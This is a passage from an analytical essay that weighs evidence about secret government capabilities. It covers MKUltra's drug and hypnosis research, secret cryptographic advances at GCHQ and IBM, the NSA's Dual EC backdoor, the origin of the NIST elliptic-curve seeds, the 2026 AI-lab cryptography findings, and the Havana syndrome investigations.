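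The programme paid for at least 149 subprojects at 86 universities and other institutions, and Marks estimated its total cost at about $10 million. The money often passed through private foundations, so many of the institutions did not know that it came from the CIA. CIA director Stansfield Turner gave a breakdown of the subprojects at a Senate hearing in August 1977 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification*, 1977). Six had tested drugs or alcohol on people without their knowledge, and some of another 19 might have done so. Eight concerned hypnosis, and four concerned magicians' techniques that could be used to slip someone a drug.

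Some of the research was systematic. Robert Hyde, a psychiatrist at Boston Psychopathic Hospital, gave LSD to colleagues, students and patients and varied the conditions one at a time. His group found that a person's reaction depended mainly on personality, surroundings and expectations. This was bad news for the CIA, because an officer who slips a drug to a stranger controls almost none of these things.

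Other experiments were plainly abusive. At a federal hospital for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, Harris Isbell kept seven men on LSD for 77 days in a row. Inmates who volunteered for his tests could choose heroin or morphine as their reward. In Montreal, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron tried to erase his patients' patterns of behaviour with drugs, long periods of induced sleep and electric shocks. The CIA paid for some of this work through a foundation.

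Gottlieb's team also wanted to know how LSD affected people who were not expecting it, and they first slipped it to one another. At a retreat in Maryland in 1953, they put it in the drink of Frank Olson, an Army chemist whose unit worked with the CIA. About ten days later he fell to his death from a New York hotel window. Officials ruled it a suicide and later accepted that the drug had contributed. His family and others doubt the ruling, partly because Gottlieb's deputy shared his room that night. Kinzer says that Olson had announced he wanted to leave the project, and that evidence suggests he may not have killed himself.

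The tests on outsiders continued. From 1955, under an arrangement with the Bureau of Narcotics, the CIA had federal drug agents give its substances to unsuspecting people, including informers and suspected criminals, in flats it paid for in San Francisco and later New York.

### What insiders said about the results

The CIA's inspector general reviewed the programme in *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963). He found the materials expensive and "often unpredictable in results", but also reported "major accomplishments both in research and operational employment". He repeated, without giving the evidence, the claim that opposing intelligence services were "highly proficient in this field".

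The inspector general was in a poor position to judge. His inspectors would normally have reviewed an inventory of the substances, with the tests and limitations of each, but Gottlieb's division kept almost no such records. Only two people fully understood the programme, and they had written down little of what they knew. He therefore had to rely on the people he was inspecting, and the praise in his report largely repeats their own views.

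The accomplishments may also have had little to do with mind control. When Gottlieb reorganised the work in 1964 under a new name, MKSEARCH, he dropped the search for a truth drug and kept seven projects, most of which supplied or tested drugs, poisons and germs. One earlier subproject developed a substance that ruined engines when added to oil, and in 1967 a CIA team used something very similar to spoil lubricants bound for Cuba. MKUltra did produce ways to poison, disorient and sabotage, but a drug that incapacitates someone for a day is much easier to find than one that makes them obey.

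Gottlieb closed MKSEARCH in 1972. In his final memo he wrote that the materials and techniques were "too unpredictable in their effect on individual human beings" to be useful in operations, and that the agency's senior operations officers disliked using them. According to *Testimony of Stephen Kinzer* (2026), a written statement to Congress, Gottlieb had conceded by 1963 that the search for mind control had failed and that no such thing existed.

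When Gottlieb testified in secret to a Senate committee in 1975, he could not or would not remember most details of the behavioural work. At the 1977 hearing, Senator Edward Kennedy said the CIA itself had acknowledged that the covert tests made little scientific sense. The agents who watched the subjects were not qualified observers and could seldom follow anyone beyond the first few hours. This criticism applies much less to hospital studies such as Hyde's, but the CIA hoped to learn from the secret dosing whether the drugs would work in the field.

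CIA officials said in 1977 that the agency had learned almost nothing in 25 years, a claim Marks called ridiculous. A former member of the team told him the team had agreed to tell Kennedy's staff no more than the staff already knew, and Marks thought several witnesses had lied under oath. He believed the search for control had failed, but wrote that he could not be certain.

Tom O'Neill, a journalist who testified beside Kinzer in 2026, thinks the search succeeded. He relies on the papers of Louis Jolyon West, a psychiatrist who always denied having worked for the CIA. The papers include letters between West and Gottlieb that prove he did, and a 14-page report from 1956 in which West claimed to have used hypnotic suggestion to replace people's true memories with false ones without their noticing. According to O'Neill's *Statement for the Record* (2026), the version the CIA gave Congress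 in 1977 had the same cover and title but only four pages. It omitted the claim and included a statement that nobody had ever studied how LSD and similar drugs affect dissociative states, in which people lose touch with their memories or surroundings.

The letters are strong evidence that West lied about his employer, but the 1956 report is much weaker evidence that the CIA could control minds, because West was describing his own success to the people paying him. ARTICHOKE officers had made a similar claim in 1952, reporting that interrogations of two suspected double agents under drugs and hypnosis "demonstrated conclusively" that the combination worked. Yet the agency kept searching for another twenty years. West also reported that LSD made people harder to hypnotise, although suggestion could overcome some of its effects.

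West may have been partly right. Psychologists have since shown in open experiments that suggestion alone can give some people false memories, such as having been lost in a shopping mall as a child. But this falls far short of controlling anyone an officer chooses. The substituted pages are suspicious, though an official would have made the same cuts to hide illegal experiments as to hide a success. The four pages may also have been an early proposal, since researchers often say that nobody has studied a subject when asking for money to study it.

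### What the destroyed files can tell

In January 1973, shortly before Helms left his post as CIA director, he and Gottlieb had the MKUltra files destroyed. The head of the agency's records centre objected in writing, but archivists burned seven boxes of substantive records.

The story came out anyway. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied illegally on Americans. President Ford appointed a commission under Vice-President Nelson Rockefeller, whose 1975 report mentioned an unnamed Army employee who had died after CIA officers gave him LSD. Marks noticed two sentences in the report about a larger programme to control behaviour and asked for the documents. A CIA employee handling such requests searched every list of the division's stored papers, and in 1977 he found seven more boxes. They held financial records that a budget office had sent to storage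 in 1970, against normal procedure, so both the destruction of 1973 and the searches of 1975 had missed them.

The destruction of the files is good evidence that Helms and Gottlieb had something to hide, but they had plenty to hide even if nothing had worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that they would have destroyed the files 90% of the time if they had found a way to control minds, and 80% of the time if they had only drugged people illegally. The destruction would then raise a 5% probability that the programme succeeded to only 5.6%. Even that increase may be too large, because an agency with a working technique would have wanted to keep the instructions. Gottlieb told the Senate that the files were of "no constructive use", though he was defending himself.

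The fire also limits what we can infer from the surviving papers. Turner told the Senate that the recovered folders were mostly vouchers and accounts, with hardly any progress reports. Even if Gottlieb had succeeded, those folders might well not show it. In the terms used earlier, their detection probability was low, so finding no sign of success in them is weak evidence that MKUltra failed.

Most of the direct testimony that MKUltra failed comes from people who were responsible for it, and by 1977 they had good reason to make it sound harmless. The 1972 memo deserves more weight than anything they told Congress, because Gottlieb wrote it in secret for colleagues, two years before the press took an interest, and a manager closing his own project would usually rather report a success.

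The budget also suggests that the CIA did not learn to control minds. MKSEARCH's annual cost fell from about $250,000 in 1964 to $110,000 in 1972, and an agency that had succeeded would hardly have let the work shrink. This evidence is incomplete, however, because another CIA office took over much of the research after 1962, including work on electrodes in animals' brains. In 1978 the agency told Marks that this office had 130 boxes of material likely to contain behavioural research, and MKUltra's accounts cannot show what was in them.

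### From one secret programme to other claims

People often argue that because MKUltra was real, some other claim is probably real too, and part of that argument is sound. MKUltra proves that a US agency drugged American citizens, hid the work from Congress and destroyed evidence. Anyone who thought American officials would never do such a thing should have changed their mind. It also shows that denials from the people involved can be worthless.

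But that bears mainly on whether a secret programme exists, the first of the four questions that any such claim combines. Take the claim that an agency can now turn strangers into killers by sending them signals through their computers. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that any agency is trying to do this and a 2% chance that such an attempt would succeed. The chance that an agency has the capability is then 0.2%. Learning about MKUltra might reasonably raise the 10% to 40%, but its failure after two decades should, if anything, lower the 2%, perhaps to 1%. That doubles the chance to 0.4%, which is still only one in 250, and the chance that anyone has used such a method is even lower.

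The argument also relies on a selected example. People remember MKUltra because documents confirmed it, and forget the rumours that came to nothing, so we cannot infer from one confirmed case what share of such claims are true. The confirmed part of a rumour also tends to be narrower than people recall. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, radicals on the American West Coast said that the CIA was involved in behaviour modification at the Vacaville prison in California. They were right that it was paying for drug tests on the inmates, but no evidence has shown that the tests gave it control over any of them.

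Members of Congress made the same leap on 30 June 2026, when a House task force on declassification held a hearing on MKUltra. One asked whether computer algorithms could push a loner into shooting at a president, and another asked about radio waves and directed-energy weapons. O'Neill said he imagined that the CIA was still using what it had learned, but that he had "no evidence of it being used, so it's a complete assumption". West had worked in the same San Francisco district as the cult leader Charles Manson in 1967, but O'Neill has never been able to show that the two men met. The day before the hearing, the National Security Archive (2026) had said it was unlikely to reveal anything new about MKUltra.

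In his written testimony, Kinzer raised the better question of whether Gottlieb's 1963 view that mind control is a myth, even if right then, still holds. He wrote that neuroscience, computing and artificial intelligence have advanced enormously since, and that secret services may have tools Gottlieb could not have imagined. His reasoning is sound, because the failure of LSD and hypnosis is weak evidence about methods that did not yet exist. But he offers no evidence that any newer method works, and that evidence would have to come from the science of the method itself, not from MKUltra. The CIA's history is also a reason not to assume that secret research will achieve a capability first. In the early 1950s its officers were years ahead of the published literature on LSD, but their lead did not help them because the drug did not do what they wanted.

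Congress could more easily find out whether such a programme exists, by asking for budgets and contracts, the kind of records that exposed MKUltra. At the hearing, Kinzer also asked for the remaining redactions in the old files to be removed. Anna Paulina Luna, who chairs the task force, said that the CIA was declassifying newly discovered MKUltra records. IANS's *US Congressional hearing examines CIA's use of universities, hospitals, prisons* (2026) also reported that these records concern a forgery programme the agency ran under the same name. They may therefore add to what is known about the CIA's conduct without showing whether anyone learned to control a mind.

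## Secret cryptography: a state lead that was real and could be measured

A secret discovery in mathematics leaves almost nothing to photograph, but historians can date several secret advances in cryptography to within a year. They can do this because outsiders later made the same discoveries and the original discoverers eventually published their records.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies spent heavily to deliver keys safely. In 1969 James Ellis, a researcher at GCHQ, was working on this problem when he found a wartime report from Bell Labs, the American telephone laboratory. Its engineers had proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it from what they heard, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise. Ellis saw that if the receiver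 took part in the encryption, the sender would need no secret. In January 1970 he showed in an internal paper that a code could work this way in principle, but he had no practical method.

Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ a few weeks earlier, found a way to encrypt messages with a public key in November 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but decoding it takes the two primes, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them. In 1974 Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson, who had been looking for a flaw in the idea, found a way for two people to agree on a shared key by exchanging numbers in public.

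Academics knew nothing of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea, together with essentially Williamson's method, in November 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised essentially the same cipher as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, when it released the internal papers, a month after Ellis died.

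GCHQ got little from its lead. The methods worked on paper, but they were slow and expensive to run on early 1970s computers, and the agency had not put them into service when the academics published.

GCHQ's lead is credible because dated papers document it. Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA from 1977 to 1981, said that his agency had known about public-key cryptography since the 1960s. He may have been right, but no dated document like GCHQ's has come to light to support him. Once someone else has published, an agency can claim to have been first whether or not it was.

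### The tables in the Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the data passing between cash machines and a central computer. An IBM team designed a cipher with technical advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the US government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES scrambles a 64-bit block of text in sixteen rounds under a 56-bit key. Each round uses eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes, to replace groups of six bits with four. Everything else in the cipher is simple enough to undo with algebra, so its security depends on the S-boxes.

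IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them. In 1976 Hellman and colleagues found patterns in them that chance would not produce, some of which seemed to strengthen the cipher and others to weaken it. Many people suspected the NSA had put in a "trap door", a hidden weakness that only it could exploit. But IBM would have had reason to keep quiet whether the tables hid a weakness or a defence, so its silence was poor evidence for either.

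The answer came from a new attack, differential cryptanalysis, which Shamir and his student Eli Biham developed in Israel from 1988. An attacker can't follow a single message through the cipher for long, because every round mixes in the unknown key. Biham and Shamir instead used pairs of messages that differ in a known way. Mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages, so it leaves the difference between them unchanged. The attacker therefore knows the difference entering a table without knowing the key.

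The tables change the difference, but unevenly. For one input difference, the first table gives the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, when an even spread would give two. An attacker can follow the most likely differences from round to round and predict the one that should appear near the end. When a pair of encrypted messages shows that difference, the attacker can work back to some bits of the key.

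*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that IBM had known about this attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. Don Coppersmith had been on the design team, which called the attack the "T attack". One of the team's rules was that no input difference could give the same output difference for more than 8 of the 32 pairs. Another rule targeted the pattern most useful to an attacker, which repeats every two rounds. With the final tables, that pattern survives two rounds only about once in 234 tries. An attacker has to get it through twelve rounds, or six repeats, which happens about once in 160 trillion tries (234 to the sixth power). Biham and Shamir estimated that an attacker would need about that many messages encrypted on the target's own machine, which made the attack impractical.

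Coppersmith was defending his own work, but the main point does not depend on his word. The tables had been public since the 1970s, and anyone who knew the attack could measure how well they resisted it. By 1990, as the Wikipedia article *Data Encryption Standard* explains, researchers could see that they resisted it far better than randomly chosen tables would have, which strongly suggested that the designers had known about the attack. The published tables contained evidence of the secret discovery, but outsiders could recognise it only after making the discovery themselves.

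Critics were right that the DES key was too short, though the cipher's tables were stronger than they had feared. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a reduced key size was enough. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, few enough that a rich organisation could hope to try them one by one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

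### How long the leads lasted

A secret lead can be measured by subtracting the date of the secret discovery from the date when someone outside published the same thing.

| Discovery | Secret | Published by outsiders | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 (GCHQ) | 1976 | 6 years |
| Cocks's cipher (RSA) | 1973 (GCHQ) | 1977 | 4 years |
| Williamson's key exchange | 1974 (GCHQ) | 1976 | 2 years |
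| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 (IBM) | 1990 | 16 years |

The last figure depends on what counts as catching up. Biham and Shamir were working on the attack in 1988, and a Dutch cryptographer, Bert den Boer, published some of the ideas that year, which would make the lead 14 years. For the NSA, 16 years is a minimum, because the agency may have known the attack before IBM did. IBM's team agreed to keep the attack secret after discussions with the agency, which thought the United States would lose an advantage over other countries if it were published.

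A long lead in one technique did not guarantee a lead in others. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, another attack on DES. It needs about a tenth as much text and does not require the attacker to choose that text. IBM's designers had adopted a rule that gave some protection against it, but Coppersmith could not recall their using a stronger rule that would have given more. He did not say whether the NSA had known of Matsui's attack.

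The table also leaves out any secret technique that nobody outside has yet rediscovered or revealed, and those may have the longest leads. It covers a period when few people outside governments studied codes. There are now thousands of academic cryptographers, so leads of 16 years should be rarer, although nobody can count the exceptions.

### Dual EC, a suspicion that proved right

The NSA did later weaken a standard. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards, approved Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

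Dual EC relies on two published constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is extremely hard. The generator keeps a secret internal number. At each step it multiplies *P* by that number to get the next internal number, then multiplies *Q* by the new one to produce its output. If whoever chose the constants knows a number *d* for which *P* = *d* × *Q*, they can take one block of output, try about 65,000 possibilities for the few bits that the generator drops, and multiply the result by *d*. That gives the generator's next internal number, and with it every later output.

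Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing *d*, and nobody outside the agency could calculate it. In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to put weaknesses into commercial encryption. The New York Times identified Dual EC as one of the results. NIST advised people to stop using it and later withdrew it. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security, a software company, $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products.

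Nobody has published *d*, so the evidence for a backdoor is the documents, the payment and the design. That evidence is strong enough that *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states without qualification that the NSA inserted one.

In both DES and Dual EC, outsiders distrusted unexplained constants. For Dual EC, they could also describe exactly how a backdoor would work. The generator was much slower than the alternatives in the same standard, so there was little honest reason to want it. An agency that wanted to plant a backdoor would be far more likely to promote it than one that didn't.

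### The origin of the elliptic curve seeds

Dual EC made people more suspicious of other constants that the NSA had supplied. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, including P-256, which much of the internet uses. A public procedure had generated each curve from an arbitrary 20-byte string called a seed. The NSA provided the seeds without explanation, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. The procedure stopped the agency from choosing a curve directly, but the agency could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

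According to the usual story, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves from joke sentences like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the wording. Enthusiasts spent years trying to guess the sentences. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, without mentioning that story. Within half an hour, Claude found that the seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

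Anyone can check this answer. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for it three years earlier, wrote his own version of the procedure, and it produced the published seeds. The seed for P-256 came from the clock setting for 16 August 1997.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, also worked out how much room this left for cheating. If the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed from it, it had about a billion options, or barely 30 bits of freedom. The method cryptographers had proposed for planting a weakness would have used 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. The procedure also produced roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why, but the allowance of 16 more than covers the difference.

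The result makes a planted weakness in these curves very unlikely. It has no bearing on whether all curves of this kind share a weakness, since nobody would have needed to plant it.

### The December 2026 announcements

Seven weeks later, governments and companies announced weaknesses that nobody had planted. These lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said jointly that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased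 models. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described the company's attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, in detail. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that such an attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. Outsiders assessing the December findings have to rely on other people's statements and behaviour.

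The most useful statement came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told reporters on 3 December, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre is part of GCHQ, which employs people able to check the mathematics. But it learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so its confirmation is stronger evidence if its own mathematicians checked the argument than if they relied on the NSA's account.

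Behaviour is harder to fake. Anthropic and OpenAI had already planned to switch their own systems to post-quantum methods in several years because of quantum computers, so only their new date counts as evidence. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The switch is expensive, and companies that doubted the findings would have little reason to hurry. Outsiders can check part of it next year, because a browser can detect which method a web server uses whenever it connects, but they cannot see the companies' internal systems. The British agency, which knows about the discovery, has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, which suggests that it does not expect attacks soon.

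The NSA's advice is public too, but the agency has recommended post-quantum methods for years, so only the urgency is new. Schneier (2026) wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the urgency surprised him. Academics, many of them European, designed the main new standards in an open competition, and rival teams spent years attacking them. This makes it less likely that the NSA is steering people towards methods it can break, a worry some readers may have after Dual EC.

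Readers cannot yet tell which algorithms are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the agency's list of methods to replace or keep that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", noting that the NSA still allowed RSA and a larger curve, P-384, for some purposes. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) replied that the agency's earlier guidance had already specified those two, so they would appear in the new list with or without an attack. If, to use invented figures, the list would look like this 95% of the time if the smaller curves were broken and 90% of the time if they were not, seeing it would raise a 40% estimate that they are broken to only 41%.

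Other hints came from people with better access. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that the government had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. That is sensible advice for protecting a network, but it describes the worst case, which may not be what was discovered.

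"Broken" is a broad term, as Schneier noted. Cryptographers use it when any attack is faster than trying every key, even if the attack would still take longer than the age of the universe. The companies could prove that they have a practical attack, without revealing how it works, by finding the private key that matches a public key chosen by an outsider. They have not done so in public, perhaps out of caution or because their attack still needs too much computing to recover a real key.

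Outsiders also can't tell whether the NSA already knew. Soghoian points out that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, and that the Snowden documents contained very little about codebreaking. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but an official could sincerely say that even if an allied agency had already found the weakness and kept it secret. The history of differential cryptanalysis shows that an agency could have known first, but nothing published so far makes that likely in this case.

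Nobody can calculate how far ahead the two companies were without dates. They said only that they had found the weaknesses "in recent months", and did not make clear whether they had found the same ones. If they had, neither was more than a few months ahead of the other, and a third laboratory with similar models could soon catch up. If they found different ones, there may be more to find. The companies could let others measure the lead later, without revealing the weaknesses now, by publishing a digital fingerprint of their dated papers, a short number that matches only those documents. Once they released the papers, anyone could confirm that the papers had existed by the date of the fingerprint.

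## Havana syndrome, 2016 to 2026

Many American diplomats and intelligence officers believe that a foreign state, probably Russia, hurt them with a beam of radio waves or sound. US officials have argued about this suspected weapon for ten years. Nobody has found one at the scene of an injury, so nobody can test it the way they could test an attack on a cipher, by running it to see whether it works. Most US intelligence agencies judged that explanation very unlikely, but in June 2026 the government withdrew the two assessments containing that judgement, calling the analysis biased.

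### What people reported

In late 2016, staff at the US embassy in Havana began reporting that they had suddenly heard a loud, unpleasant noise or felt pressure in their ears. Most episodes lasted about 30 seconds, according to The Washington Times (2026). Headaches, dizziness, ringing ears, nausea and trouble concentrating followed, and some staff were still ill years later and had to retire.

American staff in China reported similar episodes in 2018. Later reports came from Austria, Colombia, Georgia, Germany, India, Poland, Russia, Vietnam and the United States. In 2021 an aide to William Burns, then CIA director, reported symptoms on a trip to India. According to *What the House report says about Havana Syndrome* (Silverman, 2026), more than 1,400 government employees and relatives had reported incidents by 2026.

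An attacker who moved from country to country would have produced this pattern, but so would warning every embassy and asking staff to report strange noises and sudden headaches.

The claim that a weapon was responsible depends on four things. Pulsed radio energy must be able to cause the injuries that patients describe. A foreign state must have a device that does this. It must have used the device on American staff. Finally, the device must account for the share of cases the claim attributes to it, from a handful to nearly all. Most of the news since 2024 has been about whether such injuries are possible and whether a foreign state has such a device, but many people have taken it as news about whether one was used.

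### Can pulsed radio energy injure people in this way?

Scientists have known since the early 1960s that people can hear radio pulses. A pulse lasting a few millionths of a second warms the head by about a millionth of a degree. The tissue expands slightly and sends a pressure wave to the inner ear, and the person hears a click or buzz. This is called the Frey effect, and it could explain why one person heard a noise that nobody else did. But the effect is not evidence that the pulses could do lasting harm.

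In 2020 a National Academies committee led by David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, judged directed, pulsed radio energy the most plausible of the mechanisms it considered. In its report, *An Assessment of Illness in U.S. Government Employees and Their Families*, the committee relied mainly on what patients felt at the start, because the symptoms that lasted for months were common in other neurological patients.

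The following year, Foster, Garrett and Ziskin (2021), who work in bioengineering and radiology, doubted in *Can the Microwave Auditory Effect Be “Weaponized”?* that anyone could turn the Frey effect into a weapon, because the effect is small and such a weapon would be impractical. They did not speculate about what had made people ill, but pointed out that nobody had detected microwaves at the sites.

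In February 2022 a second panel, which Relman also chaired, reached a view close to that of the first. ODNI's summary, *Complementary Efforts on Anomalous Health Incidents*, reports that the panel received dozens of briefings and more than 1,000 classified documents, and spoke to people who had reported incidents. The panel was not asked who might be responsible. It concluded that known medical or environmental conditions could not easily explain some of the cases, and that pulsed electromagnetic energy, especially at radio frequencies, was a plausible cause of the "core characteristics". Ultrasound was also plausible, but only at close range. The panel ruled out audible sound, chemical and biological agents, and ordinary microwave heating as explanations on their own.

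"Plausible" here means that the mechanism could produce the symptoms, not that it probably did. The panel chose its cases by four core characteristics, listed in its redacted report, IC Experts Panel (2023): a sudden noise or pressure, sometimes in only one ear or on one side of the head; other symptoms at almost the same moment; a strong sense that the noise or pressure came from a particular direction; and no known environmental or medical cause. The last criterion excludes every case that already had an ordinary explanation, so the panel could find cases that fitted a weapon but could not tell how common they were.

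Experiments have given the theory less support. According to the National Intelligence Council's January 2025 assessment, most tests in US government-linked laboratories had found no harmful effects from radio signals, although a few recent ones had given mixed preliminary results.

In 2024 a government scientist in Norway, a leading opponent of the weapon theory, built a machine that emits powerful microwave pulses and tested it on himself to prove that it was harmless. He developed neurological symptoms similar to those of Havana syndrome, according to four people who spoke anonymously to Strobel and Nakashima for *CIA, Pentagon investigated secret ‘Havana syndrome’ device in Norway*, though one of the four said his symptoms differed from those of a "classic" case. His scepticism makes the result more persuasive, because someone who expects no harm is unlikely to develop symptoms from worry.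 But he was only one person, and nobody has published his medical records, the strength of the pulses or a comparison with the machine switched off.

Even if his machine injured him, an attacker would need to cause the same injury from farther away. The intensity of a spreading beam falls with the square of the distance, so a device that harms someone one metre away would need 2,500 times the power to deliver the same dose at 50 metres. A larger antenna could narrow the beam and reduce the power needed, but it would be harder to hide. Walls would also absorb some of the energy.

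### Does a foreign state have such a device?

In 2023 US agencies found "no credible evidence" that an adversary had a weapon or listening device that was causing the incidents. Most of the public evidence that an adversary might have such a weapon dates from 2024.

CBS News' *Havana Syndrome mystery continues*, from a joint investigation with the Russian exile magazine The Insider and Germany's Der Spiegel, described a document about Unit 29155, a Russian military intelligence unit known for assassinations and sabotage. The document recorded a bonus for an officer who had worked on the "potential capabilities of non-lethal acoustic weapons". Christo Grozev, the journalist who found it, called it the closest thing to a receipt. It is good evidence that the unit was interested in such weapons, but the wording suggests research into what they might do rather than a finished weapon. It also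 refers to sound, and the 2022 panel had ruled out audible sound, and ultrasound from a distance, as explanations for the core cases.

One of the people who spoke to Strobel and Nakashima said the Norwegian scientist had built the machine from "classified information", which suggested that it copied a design that spies had stolen from another country. If so, some state had at least the plans for such a device.

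In the last days of the Biden administration, undercover US agents bought a foreign-made device that emits pulsed radio waves. It cost more than $10 million and contains some Russian parts, according to Lillis. Scientific American's *Pentagon Reportedly Testing Radio Wave Device Linked to ‘Havana Syndrome’* reported that the Defense Department has been testing it. More than a year after the purchase, officials had not established who built it.

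The Russian parts are weak evidence of a Russian weapon because people in many countries can buy Russian components. The price also gave sellers a reason to offer whatever the Americans were looking for. In the Iraq case, US agencies relied on documents about African uranium that turned out to be forgeries. But this device can be switched on, and tests could show whether a machine of that size harms animals. That would help with the first link, even if nobody ever traces the device to a government.

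### Did anyone use it on American staff?

The public case against Russia is circumstantial. CBS News reported that several Americans fell ill in the same neighbourhood of Tbilisi, Georgia, in October 2021. The day before the incidents began, someone had intercepted a nearby phone call in which a man asked in Russian, "Is it supposed to have blinking green lights?", and whether to leave "it" on all night. The journalists said they did not know what he meant. The son of Unit 29155's commander had turned off his phone at the time, and someone logged into his email account from Tbilisi. The wife of a Justice Department official at the US embassy was shown a photograph of the son. She said he looked like a man she had seen outside her house on the day she fell ill, but she could not be certain.

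If these details are right, they make it more likely that members of the unit were in Tbilisi. But Russian intelligence officers have many reasons to visit Georgia, which borders Russia. The identification is weak because the journalists sent the woman only one photograph, more than two years after the event.

Greg Edgreen, a retired Army officer who investigated the incidents for the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2021 to 2023, thinks Russia was responsible. He told CBS News that the people affected were among the agency's best officers and consistently had some connection with work against Russia. That would be strong evidence if few other officers had such a connection, but a US intelligence agency probably assigns many of its best people to work on Russia. Those people also have the most reason to suspect a Russian attack when they feel ill. An investigator would have to compare the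 affected officers with similar officers who reported nothing before using the pattern as evidence.

On the other side, US agencies intercepted conversations in which adversaries expressed surprise at the incidents and denied involvement. People who don't know they are being overheard have less reason to lie, so these conversations deserve more weight than Moscow's public denials. They don't rule out a small secret operation, though. Most of Saddam Hussein's generals did not know that he had given up his weapons, and Russian officials outside a unit of assassins might not have known what it was doing either.

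The agencies' investigations of hundreds of incidents also found no attacker. When Burns became CIA director, he expected to learn that Russia was responsible, and he started a broad investigation. He gradually changed his mind as investigators failed to link any state to a case. This is evidence against the theory that the agency never wanted to find an attacker, although it does not rule out bias among the analysts who advised him.

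### How the agencies judged each link

In January 2022 the CIA reported interim findings that no adversary was running a sustained worldwide campaign, but it continued to investigate whether one had been involved in some cases. In the March 2023 assessment, five agencies judged foreign responsibility very unlikely. Two others judged it unlikely, with low confidence, partly because they considered radio energy a plausible cause.

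The assessment of January 2025 gave separate judgements on capability and use. Seven parts of the intelligence community, which it calls components, took part:

| Question | Five components | The other two |
|---|---|---|
| Does a foreign actor have a device that could cause the symptoms? | Very unlikely | One said likely, for some of the symptoms; one said roughly even chance |
| Has a foreign actor used a novel weapon on even a few of the people affected? | Very unlikely | One said roughly even chance; one said unlikely |
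| Judging by intelligence on foreign actors, did one cause any incident? | Very unlikely | One said unlikely; one abstained |

Two of the five had moderate to high confidence in their overall judgement, and three had moderate confidence. The other two had low confidence in theirs. All seven agreed that years of work had produced no "compelling" reporting tying a foreign actor to any specific incident. According to Strobel and Nakashima, the two that shifted were the National Security Agency and the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose rocket analysts had not known the dimensions of Iraq's rocket in 2002.

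The component that gave even odds on use was almost certainly the one that thought the capability likely, because the other gave a "roughly even chance" only to the development of a weapon. On the standard scale, "roughly even" starts at 45% and "likely" ends at 80%, so this component's estimates imply at least a 56% chance (45/80) that a state with such a device had used it on Americans.

A state that has a weapon will not necessarily use it. The Soviet Union kept biological weapons for decades, and there is no good evidence that it used them. The two intelligence components changed their minds because of new reporting on foreign research, which is direct evidence only about whether a foreign state had a weapon. Neither thought the intelligence about foreign actors made an attack as likely as not.

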